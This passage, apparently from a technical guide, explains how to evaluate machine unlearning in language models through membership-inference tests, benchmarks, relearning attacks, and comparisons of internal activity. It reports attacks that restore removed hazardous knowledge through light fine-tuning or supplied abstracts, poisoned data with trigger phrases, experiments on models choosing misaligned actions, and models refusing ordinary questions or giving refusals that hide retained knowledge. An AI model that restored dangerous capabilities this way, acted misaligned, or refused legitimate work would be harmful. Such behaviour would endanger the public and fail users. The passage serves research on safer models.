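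Dividing by the retrained model's AUC accounts for differences between the two groups of articles that are unrelated to training. But *EvoMU* (2026) notes that this attack's results can vary a lot between random samples of the data, so the team should repeat the test on several splits.

The table shows some of the results for news. The middle columns give the overlap between a model's answers and the correct ones, from 0 to 100.

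| Model | Questions on forgotten articles | Questions on retained articles | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8% |
| Retrained | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 5.2% |
| NPO with training on retained articles | 54.6 | 40.5 | 105.8% |

Of the eight methods, gradient ascent came closest to zero leakage, but its model could no longer answer questions about anything. The version of NPO in the table made the forgotten articles look much too unfamiliar, yet its model still answered questions about them better than the retrained model did. A method can therefore make a text look unfamiliar without removing what the model learned from it.

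### Testing one example at a time

Both of these tests pool the forgotten examples, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose retrained models have an average loss of 0.1 on an ordinary cat photograph and 4 on the cat labelled "chair", while an unlearned model has losses of 1.1 and 3. The unlearned model has forgotten the first photograph too thoroughly and the second not thoroughly enough, but its average loss across the two is 2.05, the same as that of the retrained models.

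KLoM, the measure that *Attribute-to-Delete* used to score its output-matching experiments, avoids this by comparing many models on each image separately.

1. Train 100 models without the forget set.
2. Train another 100 on all the data, and apply the unlearning method to each.
3. For one image, record every model's margin, which measures how strongly it favours the correct category over the others.
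4. Sort the margins into 20 bins. Let p be the share of retrained models in a bin and q the share of unlearned models, and calculate

KLoM = sum over bins of p × ln(p/q)

5. Repeat for other images from the forget set, the retain set and a set that no model trained on.

If 60 retrained models fall in one bin and 40 in another, while the unlearned models split 90 to 10, KLoM is 0.31. If all the unlearned models fall in the first bin, KLoM rises to 3.9. An empty bin counts as having a share of 0.00001, which limits the score to about 12. Two groups of 100 retrained models would differ slightly by chance, so the team should calculate the KLoM between two such groups as a baseline.

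*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) introduced U-LiRA, a membership test that also treats each example separately. An efficient version works as follows.

1. Train many models on random halves of the data, and make each one unlearn several random forget sets.
2. Choose an example. Collect the outputs on it from models that unlearned it and from models that never trained on it, and fit a bell curve to each group.
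3. Take an unlearned model that was not part of step 2, and record its output on the example.
4. Guess "unlearned" or "never seen", depending on which curve makes that output more likely.
5. Repeat with equal numbers of unlearned and unseen examples. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

In the toy example, if the company leaves its model centred on 5, someone who knows both bell curves can tell it from a model retrained without the 9 about 84% of the time. After the company subtracts 1.8, the accuracy falls to 54%.

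Hayes and colleagues compared this test with the weaker ones common in unlearning research, which apply a single rule to every example. On image classifiers and a language model, the weaker tests made unlearning look considerably more private than it was. An attacker who uses one cut-off for every example misses a lot, because a cut-off that suits an ordinary cat photograph doesn't work for a mislabelled one.

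They also found that several methods protected some of the forgotten examples but left others more exposed. Two leading methods made more than half of the retained training examples easier to identify, so people who never asked for deletion could lose privacy because someone else did. The order of the training batches also strongly affected which examples were exposed, so the results for one unlearned model may not hold for another.

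A classifier that answers at random can pass U-LiRA. *Attribute-to-Delete* illustrates this with a method that ruins every model so that the margin is always 7. Since 7 fits the "unlearned" curve perfectly, the test's guess is "unlearned" for every image. This is correct for forgotten images and wrong for unseen ones, so the test's overall accuracy is 50%, which is a perfect score for the unlearning method. In practice, the researchers could bring the test's accuracy on gradient ascent close to 50% by letting the model's ordinary accuracy drop by 20%.

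KLoM detects the ruined model because retrained models still classify most images correctly, and their margins rarely fall in the same bin as a constant 7.

KLoM needs about 100 unlearned models, while U-LiRA usually needs around 2,000. U-LiRA can reuse a few dozen trained models, because each can unlearn many different forget sets. Both tests are practical for small image classifiers but not for large language models.

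### Tests without a reference

Many benchmarks for language models do not include the retrained model. *RWKU* (2024) targets knowledge of 200 famous people for removal and tests for it with 13,131 prompts, more than half of them adversarial attempts to get the model to reveal that knowledge. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions to measure hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A lower score counts as better on both.

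Yoon and colleagues audited four benchmarks and conclude that RWKU and WMDP measure how well a method suppresses knowledge, which may be useful but is weak evidence of whether the model matches a retrained one. TOFU compares the model with a retrained one, but several later papers used its questions without the retrained model and counted wrong answers as forgetting. MUSE uses a retrained model for its privacy score, but for memorised text and facts it treats lower scores as better.

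The MUSE results show the problem with treating lower scores as better. The retrained model scored 33.1 on questions about news articles it had never trained on, and 28.9 on questions about the Harry Potter books. Gradient ascent scored 0 on both. By the benchmark's criterion, it did better than the reference, although 0 is as far from 33.1 as the original model's score is, give or take two points. On a test with four options, a score far below the 25% expected from guessing is a sign of remaining knowledge, because a model has to recognise the right answers to avoid them so consistently.

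On some tests, successful unlearning raises a model's score. With the RESTOR benchmark, researchers train a model on false statements about subjects it already knew, apply an unlearning method, and check whether the correct answers return, so refusing to answer doesn't raise the score. On this benchmark, the checkpoint method described earlier came close to a model never trained on the false documents. But a model that gives the right answers again may still relearn the false ones faster than one never trained on them.

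Yoon and colleagues also recommend testing for skills that a model acquired from the forget set. Suppose a company trained its model, without permission, on another developer's worked solutions to mathematics problems, and then had to remove them. A model that refuses to answer those problems would pass most benchmarks, so the better test is to give it new problems and compare its score with the retrained model's. If the retrained model is worse at mathematics than the original, the unlearned model should be too.

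Mixed questions are another way to find crude suppression. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built the BLUR benchmark from several older ones. They joined questions about forgotten material to unrelated questions, and replaced wrong options in ordinary multiple-choice questions with terms from the forgotten subject. In one algebra question, a wrong numerical answer became "Mpro", the name of a viral protein. The correct answer did not change, but some unlearning methods had made models react to the term itself. Existing methods did much worse on BLUR than on the original benchmarks, and simple gradient ascent often matched newer methods.

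Hu and colleagues also give an example where they think the right behaviour is unclear. A developer has removed a model's knowledge of biological weapons, and a user asks the model whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. Botulinum toxin is both a medicine and a potential weapon. A never-trained reference determines the right behaviour, at least in principle, because the model should answer as often and as well as retrained models do.

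### Relearning tests

A model may still contain what it learned even when its outputs match the reference's, as the networks that relearned Korean too quickly showed. In a relearning test, researchers train the unlearned model a little further and see how fast it relearns the forgotten material. The further training should not contain the answers to the test questions, since any model could learn them from it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, therefore used material that gives away little or nothing about the answers. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that they could undo the unlearning of business knowledge by training on subjects such as chemistry.

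Researchers disagree about which kinds of harmless text bring knowledge back. Hu and colleagues graded texts by how close they were to the forgotten subject. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, the texts ranged from descriptions of Harry to general writing about magic to meaningless filler. Earlier results from BLUR suggested that text on closer subjects restored more knowledge. Yoon, Hong and colleagues point out that the sets differed in size, so the models had trained for different numbers of steps. When they trained on each set for the same number of steps and took the best result from any point in training, most of the difference disappeared. For Harry Potter, even the filler restored about as much knowledge as the other texts.

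Researchers suspected that the form of the further training examples mattered more than their subject, and tested this on ten TOFU authors whose names a model had unlearned. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, training on other questions about the same authors restored none of the forgotten names. Training on questions that asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the test questions, restored some within a few steps. These examples did not contain the forgotten names, so the model must have kept them in some way.

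That conclusion is fairly safe even without a control, because a retrained model could hardly guess the full name "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" from a date and place of birth. But the first set includes both this author's name and his birthplace, so a retrained model could work out the answer from the new training alone. Some answers about the virus documents will also be guessable from textbooks, so the team would need retrained models to tell relearning from ordinary learning.

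*Erased, but Not Gone* includes such a control. The researchers took image classifiers that sorted photographs into ten categories, removed one category from them, and then trained the models on five images from that category. They counted how many passes through those images a model needed to reach 90% accuracy on new images from the category.

| Model | Runs that reached 90% | Passes needed | Accuracy on other categories at that point |
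|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

The models unlearned with SSD and POUR-D recovered the category sooner than any retrained model, and kept more of their other abilities while doing so. This is good evidence of leftover knowledge, although three runs per method is very few. SCRUB's speed is harder to interpret, because a model that has lost every other category might be labelling everything as the new one.

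The Amnesiac models never recovered. A developer worried about misuse would welcome that, but it may still mean the models differ from the reference. If 70% of retrained models recover, three failures in a row would happen only about 3% of the time. A team that wants to match the reference should therefore check for models that relearn too slowly as well as too fast.

### Comparing activity inside the network

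The same researchers also compared the classifiers' internal activity with that of ten retrained models. They recorded the activity in the second-to-last layer for a set of images, and calculated how similar it was for every pair of images. This gives a table of similarities for each network. If K and L are the tables for two networks, the measure, called CKA, is

CKA = (K · L) ÷ (size of K × size of L)

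K · L is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and the size of K is the square root of K · K. CKA is 1 when the two networks treat the same images as similar to the same degree. CKA doesn't depend on which neurons each network uses, so it avoids the main problem with comparing weights.

Retrained models also differ from one another. The researchers resampled the ten models 10,000 times and found that the CKA between pairs ranged from about 0.78 to 0.84 on images from the removed category. They counted an unlearned model as different if at least 95% of its comparisons fell outside this range.

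| Model | Accuracy on removed category | Accuracy on other categories | Average CKA with retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.58 |
| Another retrained model | 0% | 98.7% | 0.80 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 99.0% | 0.52 |
| SSD | 0% | 97.4% | 0.60 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 97.9% | 0.09 |

All three unlearned models match the retrained one in accuracy, but none matches it internally, and SCRUB's model is further from the retrained models than the original was. The researchers tested seven methods on six such internal measures. Every method fell outside the range on at least four, while the extra retrained model fell inside it on five, with an inconclusive result on the sixth.

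The test can show that a model differs from the retrained models, if it falls outside their range, but not that it matches them, because these measures may miss some differences. A difference may not matter to users, since two networks can give identical answers with different internal activity. For the safety team, a difference is mainly a reason to run a relearning test, especially if the company plans to publish the weights.

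### What each test needs and what a pass leaves open

| Test | What it needs | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU's two-sample test | One retrained model and several hundred questions | No detectable difference in how the models rate right and wrong answers overall | Errors that cancel out, damage to other abilities, variation between training runs |
| MUSE's privacy score | One retrained model and similar unused texts | The attack finds forgotten texts about as familiar as it does with the retrained model | Stronger attacks, knowledge of the texts' contents, damage to other abilities |
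| KLoM | About 100 retrained and 100 unlearned models | Similar outputs on each example tested | Other inputs, and knowledge that the outputs don't show |
| U-LiRA | Dozens of trained models and about 2,000 rounds of unlearning | An attacker can't tell forgotten examples from unseen ones | Whether the method has ruined the model |
| RWKU and WMDP | Only the questions | The model rarely gives the unwanted answers | Whether a retrained model would give them |
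| RESTOR | False training documents and a model never trained on them | Correct answers have returned | Whether traces of the false documents remain |
| Relearning test | Further training, repeated on several retrained models | The forgotten material returns no faster than in retrained models | Other training texts and longer training |
| Internal comparison | About ten retrained models and access to the network's activity | These measures find no difference | Differences in other layers or on other measures |

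## Deciding whether the never-trained model is the right target

Even if the assistant passes every test the safety team can run, and its answers about viruses vary just as those of the retrained models do, it may still not be the model the team wanted. It meets the specification, but the specification defines only which data the assistant may have learned from, not what it should do.

### What the reference gets right

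Yoon and colleagues show how vague a request to forget can be without a reference model. "Forget Stephen King" might cover facts about his life, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations. If a model has to forget that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital. If the request instead lists documents and asks for the behaviour of a model trained without them, each of these questions has an answer that someone could in principle find by retraining, and nobody has to write the good answers in advance.

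The reference also penalises overcorrection, because an assistant that refuses every question about viruses doesn't match the retrained models. To match them, an assistant must also lose any useful skill that came only from the forget set.

These advantages matter most when the complaint is about the use of the data. The safety team's complaint is about what people could do with the model, and most of the objections below are based on that difference.

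### Knowledge the model can work out or be given

A model can learn a fact that none of its training documents states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a language model only on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then say that the unnamed city was Paris and use this to answer other questions, without examples in the prompt and without writing out its reasoning. A filter for documents identifying the city would have removed nothing.

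*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports a similar problem with TOFU's invented authors. A model never trained on the forgotten authors still gave correct information in a considerable share of its answers about them, even on some questions that seemed hard to guess. The paper suggests that the forgotten authors resemble the retained ones closely enough for the model to infer some of the facts.

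Yoon and colleagues reply that this is not a failure, because a retrained model and a correctly unlearned one should both be able to give any answer that the retained data support. That is a good reply to someone who asked a company to delete a record, but it doesn't help the safety team, because a method pieced together from textbooks is as dangerous as one copied from a paper. The team could remove the textbooks too, but it would lose their harmless uses and still couldn't be sure of finding every combination of hints.

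A user can also supply the missing knowledge. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that represents a cat as something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger as a big striped cat, and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. Even if a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model keeps "big" and "striped", which it uses for zebras, so a user can define a tiger in the prompt and the model can reason about tigers again. No unlearning method can remove a concept more thoroughly than never training on it, so the problem affects every method.

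Shumailov and colleagues argue for the idea without testing it, but O'Brien and colleagues later tested it on their filtered models. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking, which trains a network to scramble its internal activity on harmful text, made them resist answering even with the abstract in the prompt. But no model withstood an attack that combined further training on hazardous text with an abstract in the prompt.

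O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right abstract could read it without the model's help. This argument is convincing for a single abstract but less so for fifty long papers that a capable model could combine. They also think the weakness could be useful, because a company that keeps its weights private could give trusted biologists access to a database of sensitive papers and withhold it from everyone else.

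Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers need to filter prompts and answers, however well they remove training data. A malicious user can learn even from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing. They rightly exclude privacy from their argument, because a model that repeats an address the user has just typed reveals nothing about its training data.

### Whether a model needs to have seen bad material

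Leaving harmful text out of training may make a model harder to control. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus abusive posts from the forum 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They used two random seeds for each mixture. They then tried to make the models less toxic, mainly by steering, which finds directions in a network's internal activity associated with toxic text and pushes the activity away from them as the model writes.

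The table shows toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 for two sets of prompts and the loss on ordinary text, which rises as steering damages the model.

| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
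| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering it was less toxic on both sets, at almost the same loss. Strong steering is harder to compare, because it damaged the exposed model more. Training on preferences between answers also worked better after exposure, lowering the ToxiGen score to 27.5, compared with 38.9 for the clean model. When more than 10% of the training data came from 4chan, steering became less effective, though it still worked better than on the clean model.

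Li and colleagues think that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more separately from other concepts, so that steering has fewer side effects. Simple classifiers applied to the network's internal activity did detect toxicity slightly better in the exposed model. The evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker. With strong steering, automated attacks succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts against the exposed model and 46% against the clean one, a difference that could be due to chance.

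To reconcile their results with those on toxicity, O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that a tendency differs from knowledge. A model needs no precise information to be rude or to try to comply with a harmful request, so it can pick up these tendencies from almost any text and may need examples to learn what to avoid. Knowledge of a laboratory method, however, is precise and comes from a small number of documents. This hypothesis fits the evidence so far.

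Rathi and Radford tested the objection using medical knowledge. They trained their largest filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones, using three seeds. The model trained with medical tokens replaced by placeholders refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained without medical documents did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The safety team's specification removes whole documents, so the second result is more relevant to it.

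Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model had an easy task because it only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, two subjects within the removed field. Removing all virology from the training data could therefore make it harder to train an assistant to refuse questions about enhancing viruses but answer those about vaccines.

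### Not knowing and saying so

A model that lacks knowledge of a subject won't necessarily indicate this in its answers. When Rathi and Radford asked their filtered models common health questions, some answers were repetitive nonsense, but others were fluent and false. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A wrong answer may be better than a right one on dangerous subjects, but a patient who asks about a medicine needs to be told that the model lacks the information.

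Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unlearners Can Lie* that an unlearned model should consistently acknowledge what it no longer knows. They define an invented answer as dishonest, even if a model retrained without the data would have invented one too. None of the nine unlearning methods they tested met all their criteria. After one method removed knowledge of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its risks to the heart, the model made up a description of the drug.

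Refusals also need checking. Gu and colleagues multiply the share of questions a model refuses by the share of those refusals it maintains when asked again. A model that refuses 80% of questions but answers half of those when asked again scores 40%. They also added "I don't know" as an option to multiple-choice questions, then replaced it with a remark about liking the weather in California. If a model chooses the remark as often as it chose "I don't know", it was responding to the option's position rather than its meaning. Some models trained to unlearn by gradient ascent failed this check. Another method made a model refuse often, but the model could still pick out many of the right answers, so it had kept knowledge that its refusals hid.

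In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) train models that handle both images and text for the two goals separately. One part of the training lowers the probability of only the words that give the answer, such as a person's name. The other teaches the model to reply like a copy of itself that has been told the information is unavailable. The forgotten name is blocked so that the model can't relearn it from the copy. On questions about invented people, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to decline appropriately, and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 49% to 1.7%.

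That last figure is suspiciously low. Chen and colleagues themselves say that a model shouldn't consistently rank the right answer last, because someone could recover the knowledge by reversing the ranking. Unless refusals counted as wrong answers, a score so far below chance suggests that the model still knew some of the right answers.

Yoon and colleagues regard false answers as an expected result of removing information. A model can match the reference and still be inaccurate, so a developer who wants it to abstain is adding a separate requirement. The safety team can build that requirement into the later stages of training by rewarding both the assistant and the retrained models for admitting ignorance. It would then have to test whether this behaviour extends to a subject the retrained models have hardly encountered.

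### A model that is harder to retrain than the reference

A developer who wants to stop people restoring dangerous knowledge to a model can do better than leaving it out of the training data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for such knowledge, as Rathi and Radford had. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the pretraining text, and trained a model on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents. So the model did process some of the removed text, but only in steps that trained it to be worse at predicting it.

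They then trained each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many millions of tokens this took. For comparison, they applied the unlearning method RMU to the document-filtered model.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
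| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Compared with document filtering alone, suppression during pretraining more than doubled the text needed at every model size, and raised it about 20-fold at the largest. General ability suffered little, though the models became somewhat worse at biology. Gradient ascent ruins many finished models, but here ordinary training continued between the ascent steps, which may have preserved the models' other abilities. Gradient ascent also worked better than six alternatives, including several that trained the model toward a specific distribution.

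The advantage grew with each increase in size, so retraining noise is unlikely to explain it, although Glarou and Jaggi pretrained only one model per setting. The protection is still small in absolute terms, since the 2.09 million tokens are about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining text and every model eventually regained the lost ability. The experiments also don't show that the trend holds for larger models or truly hazardous subjects.

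A model can therefore be safer than one never trained on the data. A specification that requires the assistant to relearn at the same speed as the reference would reject a DETER model for relearning too slowly. That makes sense for someone testing whether the data left a trace, but it would be strange for the safety team to reject a safer model for this reason.

### Goals that come from a policy

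Yoon and colleagues distinguish goals defined by a dataset, such as "remove the effect of these records", from goals defined by a policy, such as "don't help anyone build a bomb". Someone has to decide whether the bomb policy covers only step-by-step instructions or also much of chemistry. A better list of documents wouldn't settle that, because the policy concerns what the model should do. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for goals defined by a dataset and judge policy goals by separate standards.

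One objection to defining the target as a model never trained on certain data is that the definition is impractical, because nobody can afford to retrain a very large model. A developer who can't retrain the model should either name a substitute for the retrained model and justify it, or claim only that the model withholds certain information. A model can do the latter reliably without resembling a retrained one.

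*Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) makes a related case for hard limits. It uses "alignment" to mean following people's intentions and values, which depend on context, and "capability control" to mean preventing certain uses in any context, including under deliberate attack. It argues for keeping the two separate because attackers exploit context, for instance by presenting a harmful request as an educational one.

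Siddiqui and colleagues recommend enforcing the limits in three places, because each method fails in a different way. Developers can control the training data, but this requires finding nearly all the relevant examples. They can change the trained model, which can work from an incomplete list of examples but often only suppresses an ability without removing it. They can also check prompts, answers and actions once the system is in use, which leaves the ability in the model.

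A hard limit covers cases that the never-trained reference allows, such as a dangerous method worked out from textbooks or pasted into a prompt. But someone must then say exactly what the limit forbids, which is work that the reference avoided. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that much knowledge has both good and bad uses. They also conjecture that most of the performance lost in safety training comes from capability control, with needless refusals as one sign.

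### Which target suits which case

For personal data, the never-trained model is the right target. The person objects to the use of their records, and a model that behaves as if it had never trained on them meets that objection. Forgetting more than that could reveal that data was deleted. The never-trained model may still invent facts about real people, so the company should add a rule against guessing about them. If the person wants the assistant never to give out their address, even from a public source, they are asking for a limit on its answers, which this target does not provide.

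The never-trained model is also the right target when training data have been poisoned, provided that it excludes all the poisoned examples, including any the developer hasn't found. The developer wants to remove everything the model learned from the poisoned data, and users need the ordinary answers a clean model would give, so refusing would be a poor substitute. The developer should test for the planted behaviour itself, such as a response to a trigger phrase. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove such behaviour.

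For hazardous knowledge, the target should be a limit on what people can do with the whole system, with the never-trained model as a minimum standard. The assistant should do no better on dangerous questions than models retrained without the hazardous data, and it should relearn that knowledge no faster. On ordinary biology it should do neither better nor worse than those models, which guards against overcorrection. The company also needs to filter what users supply in prompts and to set a hard limit wherever the retrained models could work out a dangerous method.

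When the problem is misaligned behaviour, the target should be a direct description of how the model should behave, and the never-trained model should be used to find causes. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding stories of AI systems behaving well to the training data reduced misaligned behaviour more than removing text about AI did. This advantage remained after assistant training, when the model given the stories and a prompt describing it as helpful, honest and harmless chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Combining the stories with filtering gave about the same result as the stories alone. The interventions lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by at most 4 points.

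The exception is misbehaviour that comes from a small, known set of harmful examples added late in training. The model fine-tuned on bad career advice, for example, rarely misbehaved before that fine-tuning. In such cases, the developer knows which examples to exclude and already has a well-behaved model from before they were added, so it can aim to match a model never trained on them.
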